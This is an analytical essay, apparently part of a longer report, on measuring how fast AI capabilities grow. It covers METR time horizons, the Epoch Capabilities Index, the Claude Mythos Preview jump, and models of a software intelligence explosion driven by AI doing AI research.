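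Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly near four months, or eightfold growth per year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives roughly four months. Its own examples imply a shorter doubling time. Claude Opus 3 completed four-minute tasks in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed twelve-hour tasks two years later, which is a 180-fold increase, or one doubling every 3.2 months. An estimate from two selected models can easily differ from a trend fitted to all of them.

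The slope is still more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, and the line moves up without getting steeper. Such an error would still affect predictions of when models will reach a particular horizon, because a factor of 2.3 corresponds to almost five months at a four-month doubling time. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler notes the public data can't rule out.

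METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

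Frontier models crossed that easy section of the scale in 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes, which means the horizon doubled every 80 days. Over the next nine months, horizons doubled every 113 days. Some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may therefore come from the easy section, although two intervals between such uncertain estimates are too little evidence to confirm this.

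### Horizons above 16 hours

Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, researchers need enough tasks on which it fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and people had completed five of those under timed conditions, while METR estimated the length of the others. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and its position depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

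Measurement problems began well below 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of a little over five hours, with a 95% interval from just under three hours to twelve. METR's progress report for February 2026 already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When asked to design new tests for AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

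Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a broader criticism, that METR's trend doesn't describe real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI to argue that the length of task its models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend would predict. Data from real work also has a selection problem, because people give harder and messier jobs to better models, which holds down the success rate. Still, Naam's evidence comes from the kind of work that a takeoff would automate. The growth rate measured on tidy software tasks is probably an upper limit on how fast AI's usefulness in research is growing.

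### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of work. Epoch AI says it drew on 41 benchmarks in June 2026. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch AI borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different exams. If some models were tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second is, which makes it possible to compare models tested on only one of them.

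Epoch AI fits the same S-shaped curve as Ho and colleagues, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs at least four results between 10% and 90% to get a score. The calculation doesn't use release dates or compute, so any trend over time comes from the benchmark results alone. In November 2026 Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI listed Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index that month.

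Ho and colleagues proposed using such an index to detect an acceleration caused by AI doing AI research. Epoch AI has already found that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models and to companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024 in data up to December 2025, and by about 14 in data up to September 2026. If 15 points a year is 90% faster than before, the earlier rate was about 8.

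The date of the bend is uncertain. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the best model 13 months later, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 1.5 points more. The curve then climbed to 142.3 by December 2024, when OpenAI released o1. But the interval around GPT-4's score runs from 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than a year's progress at the new rate. If GPT-4 was near the bottom of that range, progress never stalled in 2023 and the bend was much gentler. The test is also designed to find a single date when the slope changes, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual. Progress has probably been faster since 2024, since the horizons show it too, but the 90% figure is rough.

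### Years of progress

Researchers can also express gains on the ECI in years of past progress, as Grace and Cotra do. A year of progress added about 8 points before April 2024 and adds about 15 now.

OpenAI's o1 scored 7 points more than o1-preview, which had come out three months earlier. That gain equals nearly 11 months of progress at the old rate and less than 6 at the new one. Both descriptions are correct, so readers can't tell how far a model advanced from "a year's progress in three months" unless they also know the rate.

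A moving baseline can also hide acceleration. Suppose the speed of progress doubles every year. A company that always compares the latest year with the one before will report the same twofold speedup each time. If it used a fixed baseline instead, it would report speedups of 2, then 4, then 8.

But a fixed baseline has to be representative. METR's estimate that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, part of the acceleration is a return to the normal rate. A claim about years of progress is useful only if it gives the baseline's dates and, preferably, the gain in points.

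### Scores without a natural unit

Ten ECI points may not represent the same amount of capability everywhere on the index. By Epoch AI's figures, a model that rises from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The same rise should take it only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and neither benchmark gives the true size of the gain.

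*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares the index to IQ. An increase from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as an increase from 85 to 100, because the spacing comes from the assumptions of the model that produced the scores. Elo ratings, used in chess, do have a unit, since a given gap always means the same chance of winning. But they measure only success against opponents, and Lewis argues that they don't carry over to anything else.

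The choice of capability scale affects what counts as a fast takeoff. Suppose a model's time horizon is one hour and doubles every four months. It will be 8 hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three. Progress is steady at three doublings a year, but the yearly gains in hours are 7, 56 and 448, which makes progress appear to accelerate sharply. The ECI, which rises roughly with the logarithm of the horizon, would also show a straight line. That line may still be misleading. If a laboratory gets little from AI until models can handle month-long projects, and a great deal after that, its research output will jump while both logarithmic measures keep rising at the same rate.

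The scale also depends on the models it measures. Researchers build new benchmarks to challenge current systems and drop those that have become too easy, which Lewis argues makes benchmarks largely a product of the models. The ECI and METR's time horizons both draw on such tests, with a strong emphasis on work that is easy to check, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than if the two were independent. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including the top two on its index, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

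Measuring the time between milestones avoids much of this dependence on the capability scale. If a model first completes a certain research project in March and another first completes a harder one in November, eight months have passed however the two achievements are scored, although the calculated rate of gain still depends on the scale. The problem returns when someone predicts the date of a future milestone, because straight-line extrapolations on different scales will generally reach it at different times. It is therefore worth stating danger thresholds as things a system can do, and treating extrapolated dates as dependent on the choice of scale.

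### Release dates and internal use

Trends like METR's plot each model by its public release date, but the company that built it has usually been using it for some time by then. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about how much Claude Mythos Preview increased their output. METR added the model to its public chart on 8 May.

The gap can be longer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models that METR studied inside the company, one of which had finished training in July 2026. None was public when METR's report came out on 5 November. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes all three as better than any model the public had seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

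Testing adds further delay. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and publishes the result only once the model is public. It posted results for o3 on the day OpenAI released it, but took 77 days after release to post them for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025. METR never measures some models, and it warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable systems.

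If the delay between internal use and release were constant, it would shift the trend line later without changing its slope, so outsiders would still measure the correct speed. A changing delay distorts the slope. Suppose companies hold new models for two months before release at the start of a two-year period and for six months at the end. Public releases then spread 24 months of internal progress over 28 months, and progress looks about 14% slower than it is. Companies might well hold models longer as they become more dangerous, so progress could appear to slow in public data during a takeoff.

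Something similar may have happened at Anthropic in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, argues that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this reading out. The estimates are less decisive. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the higher figure. The public models already suggested an acceleration, and the unreleased ones made it easier to see.

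The size of the lag between a company's best internal and best public models matters more than the lag's effect on the slope. If time horizons double every four months, a six-month lag means the best internal model has a time horizon 2.8 times as long as outsiders can measure. On the ECI, six months of progress at the recent rate is about 7 points, roughly the gain from o1-preview to o1.

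## Converting one measure into the other

A calendar rate such as 15 ECI points a year depends on how much capability developers gain from each tenfold increase in effective compute and how many tenfold increases they make in a year.

gain per year = gain per OOM of effective compute × OOMs of effective compute added per year

The OOMs cancel, so the equation is true by definition, just as a car's kilometres per hour equal its kilometres per litre times the litres it burns per hour. If the rates change over a period, the equation holds for their averages.

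Because effective compute is training compute times the software factor, the OOMs of the two add:

OOMs added per year = log₁₀(yearly growth in training compute) + log₁₀(yearly growth in software)

Outsiders can estimate the gain per year from released models, but for closed models they have to infer training compute from chip purchases, prices and guesses about how long training ran. Even developers have trouble measuring software progress. They can compare last year's methods with this year's on small models, but repeating the comparison at the frontier would cost about as much as a new flagship model. Outsiders therefore usually calculate a closed model's gain per OOM by dividing the measured yearly gain by the estimated yearly growth in compute and software.

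### A worked example

Suppose the best ECI score rises 15 points a year and training compute grows fivefold (0.70 OOMs) a year, close to the 4.5-fold rate that Tadepalli gives. The table's figures are all calculated from these assumptions and three of the estimates of software progress.

| Software progress per year | OOMs of effective compute per year | ECI points per OOM | Points per year if training compute stopped growing |
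|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 | 12.8 | 6.1 |
| 6× | 0.70 + 0.78 = 1.48 | 10.2 | 7.9 |
| 60× | 0.70 + 1.78 = 2.48 | 6.1 | 10.8 |

The calendar rate is 15 points a year in every row, but the gain per OOM varies twofold. If compute and software both keep growing as before, every row gives the same forecast of another 15 points next year. The forecasts differ if either growth rate changes. The last column assumes that training compute stops growing while software keeps improving at its old rate. Annual progress then falls by about 60% in the first row but by less than 30% in the last.

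### Distance divided by speed

To estimate how long takeoff will last, Davidson used the speed at which effective compute grows:

takeoff time ≈ effective-compute gap / OOMs of effective compute added per year

The gap is again between AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can readily perform 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give three cases, labelled "very tentative".

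| Case | Gap | Speed | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 OOM | 2 OOMs a year | Half a year |
| Median | 3.5 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs a year | About 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs a year | 16 years |

The gap varies eightfold and the speed fourfold, so the takeoff times differ by a factor of 32.

One argument for a small gap is that brain size seems to have a large effect on intelligence, both among humans and across animals. Another is that automating just 20% of a job is hard in practice, so AI that can do it may be close to doing the rest. Arguments for a large gap are that the economy contains a huge variety of tasks, that AI seems much better suited to some than to others, and that some kinds of AI cost far more to train. None of these arguments directly provides a numerical estimate of the gap.

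The speed comes from spending, hardware and algorithms. In the decade before the slides, higher spending added about 0.5 OOMs a year to the largest training runs, cheaper computation added 0.1, and better algorithms added the equivalent of 0.4, for a total of about one OOM a year. In the median case, spending adds only 0.3 a year during takeoff, because developers are limited by their budgets and the world's supply of AI chips. Cheaper computation adds 0.2 and algorithms add 0.8, because AI systems are helping with the research by then.

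In the full report, Davidson simulated how these quantities change. He first assumed that nobody put the AI systems to work and progress came only from human investment. Effective compute grew by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, and by 0.4 once developers could no longer give a rising share of the world's AI chips to a single training run. At an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, crossing his best-guess gap of 4 OOMs took eight years. Adding more of the bottlenecks in research and investment lengthened this to about twelve years. Letting AI automate part of the research and of the wider economy shortened it to about five.

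Davidson then ran the simulation many times with assumptions drawn at random. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

In these runs, the distance is shorter and the speed is higher when AGI is easy to build. If AGI needs only two OOMs more effective compute than today's largest training run, the remaining gap can't be larger than two OOMs. Developers would also still be using a small share of the world's AI chips, so they could cross much of the gap by buying or renting more. Many of the takeoffs that lasted less than a year combined a short distance with a high speed in this way.

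Recent growth has been faster than in the slides' median case. Fivefold growth in training compute and Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold software progress add up to 1.7 OOMs a year, which would cross 3.5 OOMs in about two years. But a higher software estimate can widen the gap as well as raise the speed. If the distance to AGI is 50 ECI points, the gap is 3.9 OOMs at 1.18 OOMs a year in the first row of the worked example, and 8.3 OOMs at 2.48 a year in the last row. Both take 3.3 years to cross. The higher software estimate shortens takeoff only if the gap comes from separate evidence, such as the comparison of brain sizes.

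Davidson notes that the model leaves out training data, the environments in which AI systems practise, and delays between developing a system and deploying it. He adds that it can't predict when AI will acquire particular dangerous abilities, such as superhuman persuasion, although these may well arrive at around the same time as abilities it can predict.

Readers have argued most about the compute needed to train AGI. One reader set it at about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and in the resulting simulation AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with runaway progress by mid-2028. Davidson's own median date for AGI was 2043. Another objection was that people won't hand over nearly all AI research until they trust the systems doing it. This doesn't change takeoff time as Davidson defines it, because he counts the tasks AI could readily automate, whether or not people let it. Distrust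 could still make the actual handover slower than his figures suggest.

### If compute growth slows

In the worked example, software improved at the same rate whether or not compute grew. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues that a slowdown in compute would also slow software, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute.

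Their model has two equations. In the first, a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute:

horizon = F(A × C)

A is the software factor, C is training compute and F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes research:

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments. The constant λ measures how much additional experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The equation leaves out research labour, so more researchers, human or AI, would make no difference without more compute. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which software improvements keep accelerating AI progress on a fixed stock of chips.

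Dividing the second equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of software, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If software improves too quickly for the available experiments, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows. If it improves too slowly, progress picks up. It settles at the rate where the two grow equally fast:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that software gets halfway to this rate within months. They also assume that developers split their research compute between experiments and training in constant proportions, so both grow at the same rate as the total. This gives their main result:

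growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and software stays the same. It is this model's version of the gain per OOM. Time horizons and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so the researchers infer that ε was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight.

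This effect is much stronger than in the worked example. If training compute grows by 0.35 OOMs a year instead of 0.70 and software progress continues at the same rate, capability growth falls by 30% in the first row and 14% in the last. Under Whitfill and colleagues' model, it falls by 50% in every row because software progress slows too.

To check whether ε is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama ones directly, though less carefully than METR normally does. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, with similar slopes in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after correcting for models trained on a less efficient balance of size and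 data.

The slope was 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. The slope and the growth of horizons and compute together imply that software improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 37-fold. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which imply that its compute will keep growing at close to the past rate until about 2028 and then grow more slowly. With this slowdown, a model that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend continued. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the past trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after compute growth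 has slowed.

The researchers also tried two changes to the model. When they allowed ε to decline with scale, as the flattening suggests it might, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. When they added research labour and kept it growing at its usual rate, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The second result assumes a human workforce, since it uses the 1.6-fold yearly growth of OpenAI's staff. Labour has about twice the weight of compute in this version of the research equation, so if AI systems could multiply the workforce much faster, slower compute growth would hold back progress far less.

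Faster growth in time horizons since 2024 is also hard to reconcile with the model. If compute hasn't sped up to match, then either software has improved faster than compute has grown or each order of magnitude of compute now brings a larger gain, and neither is possible in the model. The forecast dates are probably too late because they start from the slower long-run trend. The result most likely to remain valid is that a compute slowdown would slow AI progress by more than the direct loss of larger training runs would, provided that AI isn't yet doing much of the research.

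### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to be a much faster advance than the company's earlier models had been. Anthropic published the evidence in the model's system card, a document describing its abilities and risks. The company had built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It plotted its best models' scores against time and fitted two straight lines that met at a chosen date, the breakpoint. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint.

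*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind these ratios. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, progress went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview, it went from 15.7 to 67.4. The results differ so much because Mythos Preview alone produces the bend. When the second line starts at Opus 4.6, the whole jump falls within two months and the line is very steep. Starting at Opus 4.5 adds months of ordinary progress, which makes the line flatter.

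The size of the jump is easier to interpret than either ratio. Going by the chart, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6. At 15.7 points a year, two months of normal progress would have added 2.6 points, leaving about 5.4 unexplained. By the conversion equation, either developers added more OOMs of effective compute than usual, through a larger training run or better software, or they got more capability out of each OOM.

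Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. If Anthropic trained a model five times the size of Opus 4.6 on the same amount of data, it used five times the compute, or 0.70 OOMs more. Fivefold yearly growth would have added only 0.12 OOMs in two months, which leaves 0.58 OOMs of extra compute. Using the gains per OOM from the worked example, this extra compute would add 7.4 points if software improves threefold a year, 5.9 if sixfold and 3.5 if 60-fold. By this arithmetic, a larger model could account for the entire excess in points under the two lower software estimates and about two thirds of it under the highest.

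Price is weak evidence of a model's size, however, and the amount of training data may have changed too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites Greenblatt's guess that the model took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, which would be roughly on the long-run trend for the industry's largest training runs. It could still have been a big step for Anthropic if the company's earlier models had used less compute than the trend. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview was the first of a new tier of models larger than Opus.

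Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. The people involved told the company in interviews that the AI models available at the time hadn't helped them much. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail but kept the advances secret. Its account is compatible with a larger model, since making a much larger model work can require new research. Outsiders can't separate the contributions of research and scale without knowing the training compute of both models.

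AI assistance is a less likely cause. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but it could speed up only the development of later models. Todd thinks the true increase is nearer 1.6 times, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on compute. There is no agreed way to convert a productivity gain into a faster pace of progress. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one its staff reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at around fivefold.

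#### How large the jump was

Mythos Preview's jump looks much smaller when the comparison includes other companies. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model 5 to 7 months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's index, which includes only Anthropic's models. Its recalculation from public benchmarks, using Epoch AI's code, puts the model about one month ahead of the trend for all developers, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a flawed coding benchmark with a better one and adding several others raised the lead to two months. Even this might be too high, because the calculation dates Mythos Preview from its announcement and every other model from its general release.

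Both results can be correct. If Anthropic's models had been behind the best ones elsewhere, a single release could catch up with the industry and still be a large jump for the company. Todd considers this one of the likelier explanations, along with chance and an unusually large training run. Anthropic's index also probably gives more weight to coding and long autonomous tasks, skills he thinks matter more for speeding up AI research. For overseers, the comparison across companies is the better measure of whether the whole field has accelerated, but the company's own trend is more relevant to overseeing research at Anthropic.

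The size of the jump also depends on the skill. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and called the model a major advance in building exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. *How good is Mythos?* pooled a smaller set of public cyber tests and found a lead of less than one month. The two analyses used different tests, and the second estimate is very rough, as its author warns.

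Converting index points into time horizons adds further uncertainty. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fits a straight line between Anthropic's scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons, and predicts a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, uses the steepest slope, and predicts 87 hours. METR's tasks are too short to test which estimate is closer to the true horizon. The 40-hour estimate seems safer because it uses the whole series of models, while the other relies on the slope between two of them.

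#### The models that followed

If Mythos Preview had started a faster trend, later models should have continued it, but Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was back on the old trend line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the line because of its size. Nine days is too short for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to Opus 4.7, so this result is evidence about the effect of scale but little evidence about whether AI was speeding up research.

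Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, is a better test. Anthropic gave it 161.29 points and the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview 158.91. That increase of 2.4 points in two months is about 14 a year, close to the old rate. Mythos 5 was therefore about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had been, and Anthropic concluded that the line had shifted upwards once and then continued at its previous slope. A one-off increase in model size would produce this pattern. If the gains were compounding, each new model should have been further above the old line than the one before it.

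The scores aren't precise enough to rule out faster progress. If progress had doubled to 28 points a year, Mythos 5 would have scored about 163.7, which is within its 95% interval of 157.32 to 165.39. In July Anthropic again found no dramatic acceleration attributable to AI when it assessed Claude Opus 5, but METR's November estimate, which included unreleased models, pointed to faster progress at the company. An upward shift in April and a steeper slope later in the year could both have happened, and an index of released models would have been slow to distinguish them.

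## Why the measures diverge when AI does the research

In the conversion equation, the yearly gain in capability depends on how many OOMs of effective compute developers add in a year. So far, people have added them by buying chips and finding better algorithms. If AI systems take over the research, the number added each year will depend on how good those systems already are. Better AI would find software improvements faster, and those improvements would make the AI better still. The capability gained per month could then rise while the capability gained per OOM stayed the same.

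New chip factories take years to build, so researchers who study this loop usually assume a company's stock of chips stays fixed and ask whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion.

### The feedback equation

Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. A is the software factor, as before. When A doubles, the company can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, or the same number of correspondingly better ones. More research effort produces improvements faster, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. One equation can represent both effects:

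dA/dt = g × A^(1+k)

Here dA/dt is the speed at which software improves, g sets the speed at the start, and k is the net strength of the loop. (This k is unrelated to the slope in Ho and colleagues' capability formula.) Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, g × A^k, which is multiplied by 2^k each time A doubles. Going from A to 2A takes exactly (1 − 2^(−k)) / (k × g × A^k), so each doubling takes 2^(−k) times as long as the last.

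Progress speeds up if k is positive and slows down if k is negative. If k is zero, software grows exponentially with a constant doubling time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| k | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings take | The tenth takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 81 months | 14 months |
| 0 | The same | 40 months | 4 months |
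| 0.05 | 3% shorter | 34 months | 2.9 months |
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 13 months | 5 days |

With k at 0.5, the first five doublings take 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 and 1 months. The next five take two months altogether, by which time software is 1,024 times as efficient as at the start. All later doublings would fit into another 13 days, so A becomes infinite 13.7 months after the start. No real software can be infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

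Ten doublings are almost exactly three OOMs. Suppose each OOM of effective compute adds 10 points to the ECI, close to the middle row of the worked example in the last section. The same path then looks like this:

| OOM of effective compute | Months taken | ECI points per OOM of effective compute | Training FLOP needed to match the starting model | ECI points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.3 | 10 | One tenth | 1.1 |
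| Second | 3.0 | 10 | One hundredth | 3.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 10 | One thousandth | 10.7 |

The example assumes a constant pace per OOM of effective compute. Each physical FLOP accomplishes ten times as much after every OOM. If every training run is the same size, the gain per OOM of physical training compute is undefined, because the formula divides by the logarithm of one, which is zero. The pace per month rises tenfold in little more than a year.

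The acceleration would also be hard to notice at first. In the worked example, sixfold software progress and fivefold growth in training compute added an OOM every eight months. Here the first OOM takes nine months, but the third takes four weeks.

### What goes into k

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in the Forethought paper on the size of a software intelligence explosion, build k from three quantities:

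k = λ × α − β

λ measures how much researchers add when they work in parallel, and is below 1 because they duplicate some of each other's work. α is the share of software progress that comes from thinking rather than from compute for experiments. β again measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

Their median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which makes k equal to 0.05. With these values, doubling the number of AI researchers makes software progress 23% faster, but the software improvement that allows the doubling also makes further progress 16% slower. The net effect is a speed-up of 3.5%. If α were 0.4, k would fall just below zero and progress would slow down. The most favourable values in their main simulations give a k of about 0.43, so the example with k at 0.5 is more explosive than any of those simulations.

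In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson illustrate the same balance with an imaginary company that has one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress fizzles out.

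Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before. The two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and every doubling takes three quarters as long as the previous one. Efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last.

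Eth and Davidson express this condition with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Other authors use the same letter and threshold for different quantities. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for the whole exponent on A, which is 1 + k. Davidson and Houlden use it for λα/β, which accounts for duplicated work and the share of progress that depends on experiments.

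An r of 1.5 therefore means a k of about 0.33 in Eth and Davidson's imaginary company, 0.1 with Davidson and Houlden's median values, and 0.5 in Ord's equation. If the first doubling takes four months, the tenth takes 15 days in the first case, about two months in the second, and five days in the third. Comparing published values of r without checking how each is defined can be badly misleading.

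### Measuring the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research by comparing how fast human researchers improved software with how fast their total effort grew. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI analysis that found training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, which ignores changes in how good they were. Similar analyses gave 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve large systems of logical conditions.

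These figures mostly cover efficiency, so Eth and Davidson raise them to a range of 1 to 4 to account for post-training and new capabilities. They lower this range to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose stock of chips has stopped growing, because the historical gains came while the compute available for experiments grew every year.

Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 for image recognition and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training can also produce a more capable model. Accounting for post-training raises it to 4. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because the easiest improvements will already have been found by the time AI takes over the research. Only the starting figure was measured directly. The adjustments nearly triple it and then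 cut it by more than two thirds, so slightly different adjustments could easily have put the final value below 1.

Tadepalli compares his own estimate with others from the literature:

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden, after adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
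| Tadepalli, efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The language-model figure is the most relevant to today's systems and the only one whose whole range is above 1. But it describes a period when compute was growing rapidly, so it probably overstates what researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

### How much progress in a year

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens once AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. With their median values, software progress becomes only 15 times as fast, because parallel researchers duplicate work and the compute for experiments stays the same. Small surveys of AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median speed-up of 8 times and a range of 2 to 32, since weaker AI systems may already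 have made many of the easy improvements.

They also assume that software has a ceiling 6 to 16 OOMs above its starting level. They reach this range by estimating that human learning is 2 to 6 OOMs more efficient than the AI's training, and that better data and learning algorithms could add 4 to 10 more. They call this part of the model guesswork. In the simulations, r declines steadily as software approaches the ceiling. From the median starting value of 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance, and progress then begins to slow.

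In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of progress occurred within one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. About 40% of the simulations fit more than three years of progress into four months, and about 10% fit more than ten. A year of progress means the combined gains from chips and software in a year at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of those gains to software, so matching three years of total progress through software takes six years' worth of software progress at its usual rate.

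Much of the 60% figure comes from the initial speed-up. Software improving eight times as fast as usual is four times the recent overall pace, so the company would make four years of progress in one year even if k were zero. Making ten years of progress in one year requires software to improve 20 times as fast as usual on average, which depends far more on continued acceleration and a distant ceiling. A lot of progress could therefore happen in a year without a software intelligence explosion.

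When the researchers let AI take over the work gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, but this version also assumed higher returns and a more distant ceiling. None of the versions includes pauses for people to understand the new systems or check that they are safe. Such pauses would add calendar time without changing the effective compute required.

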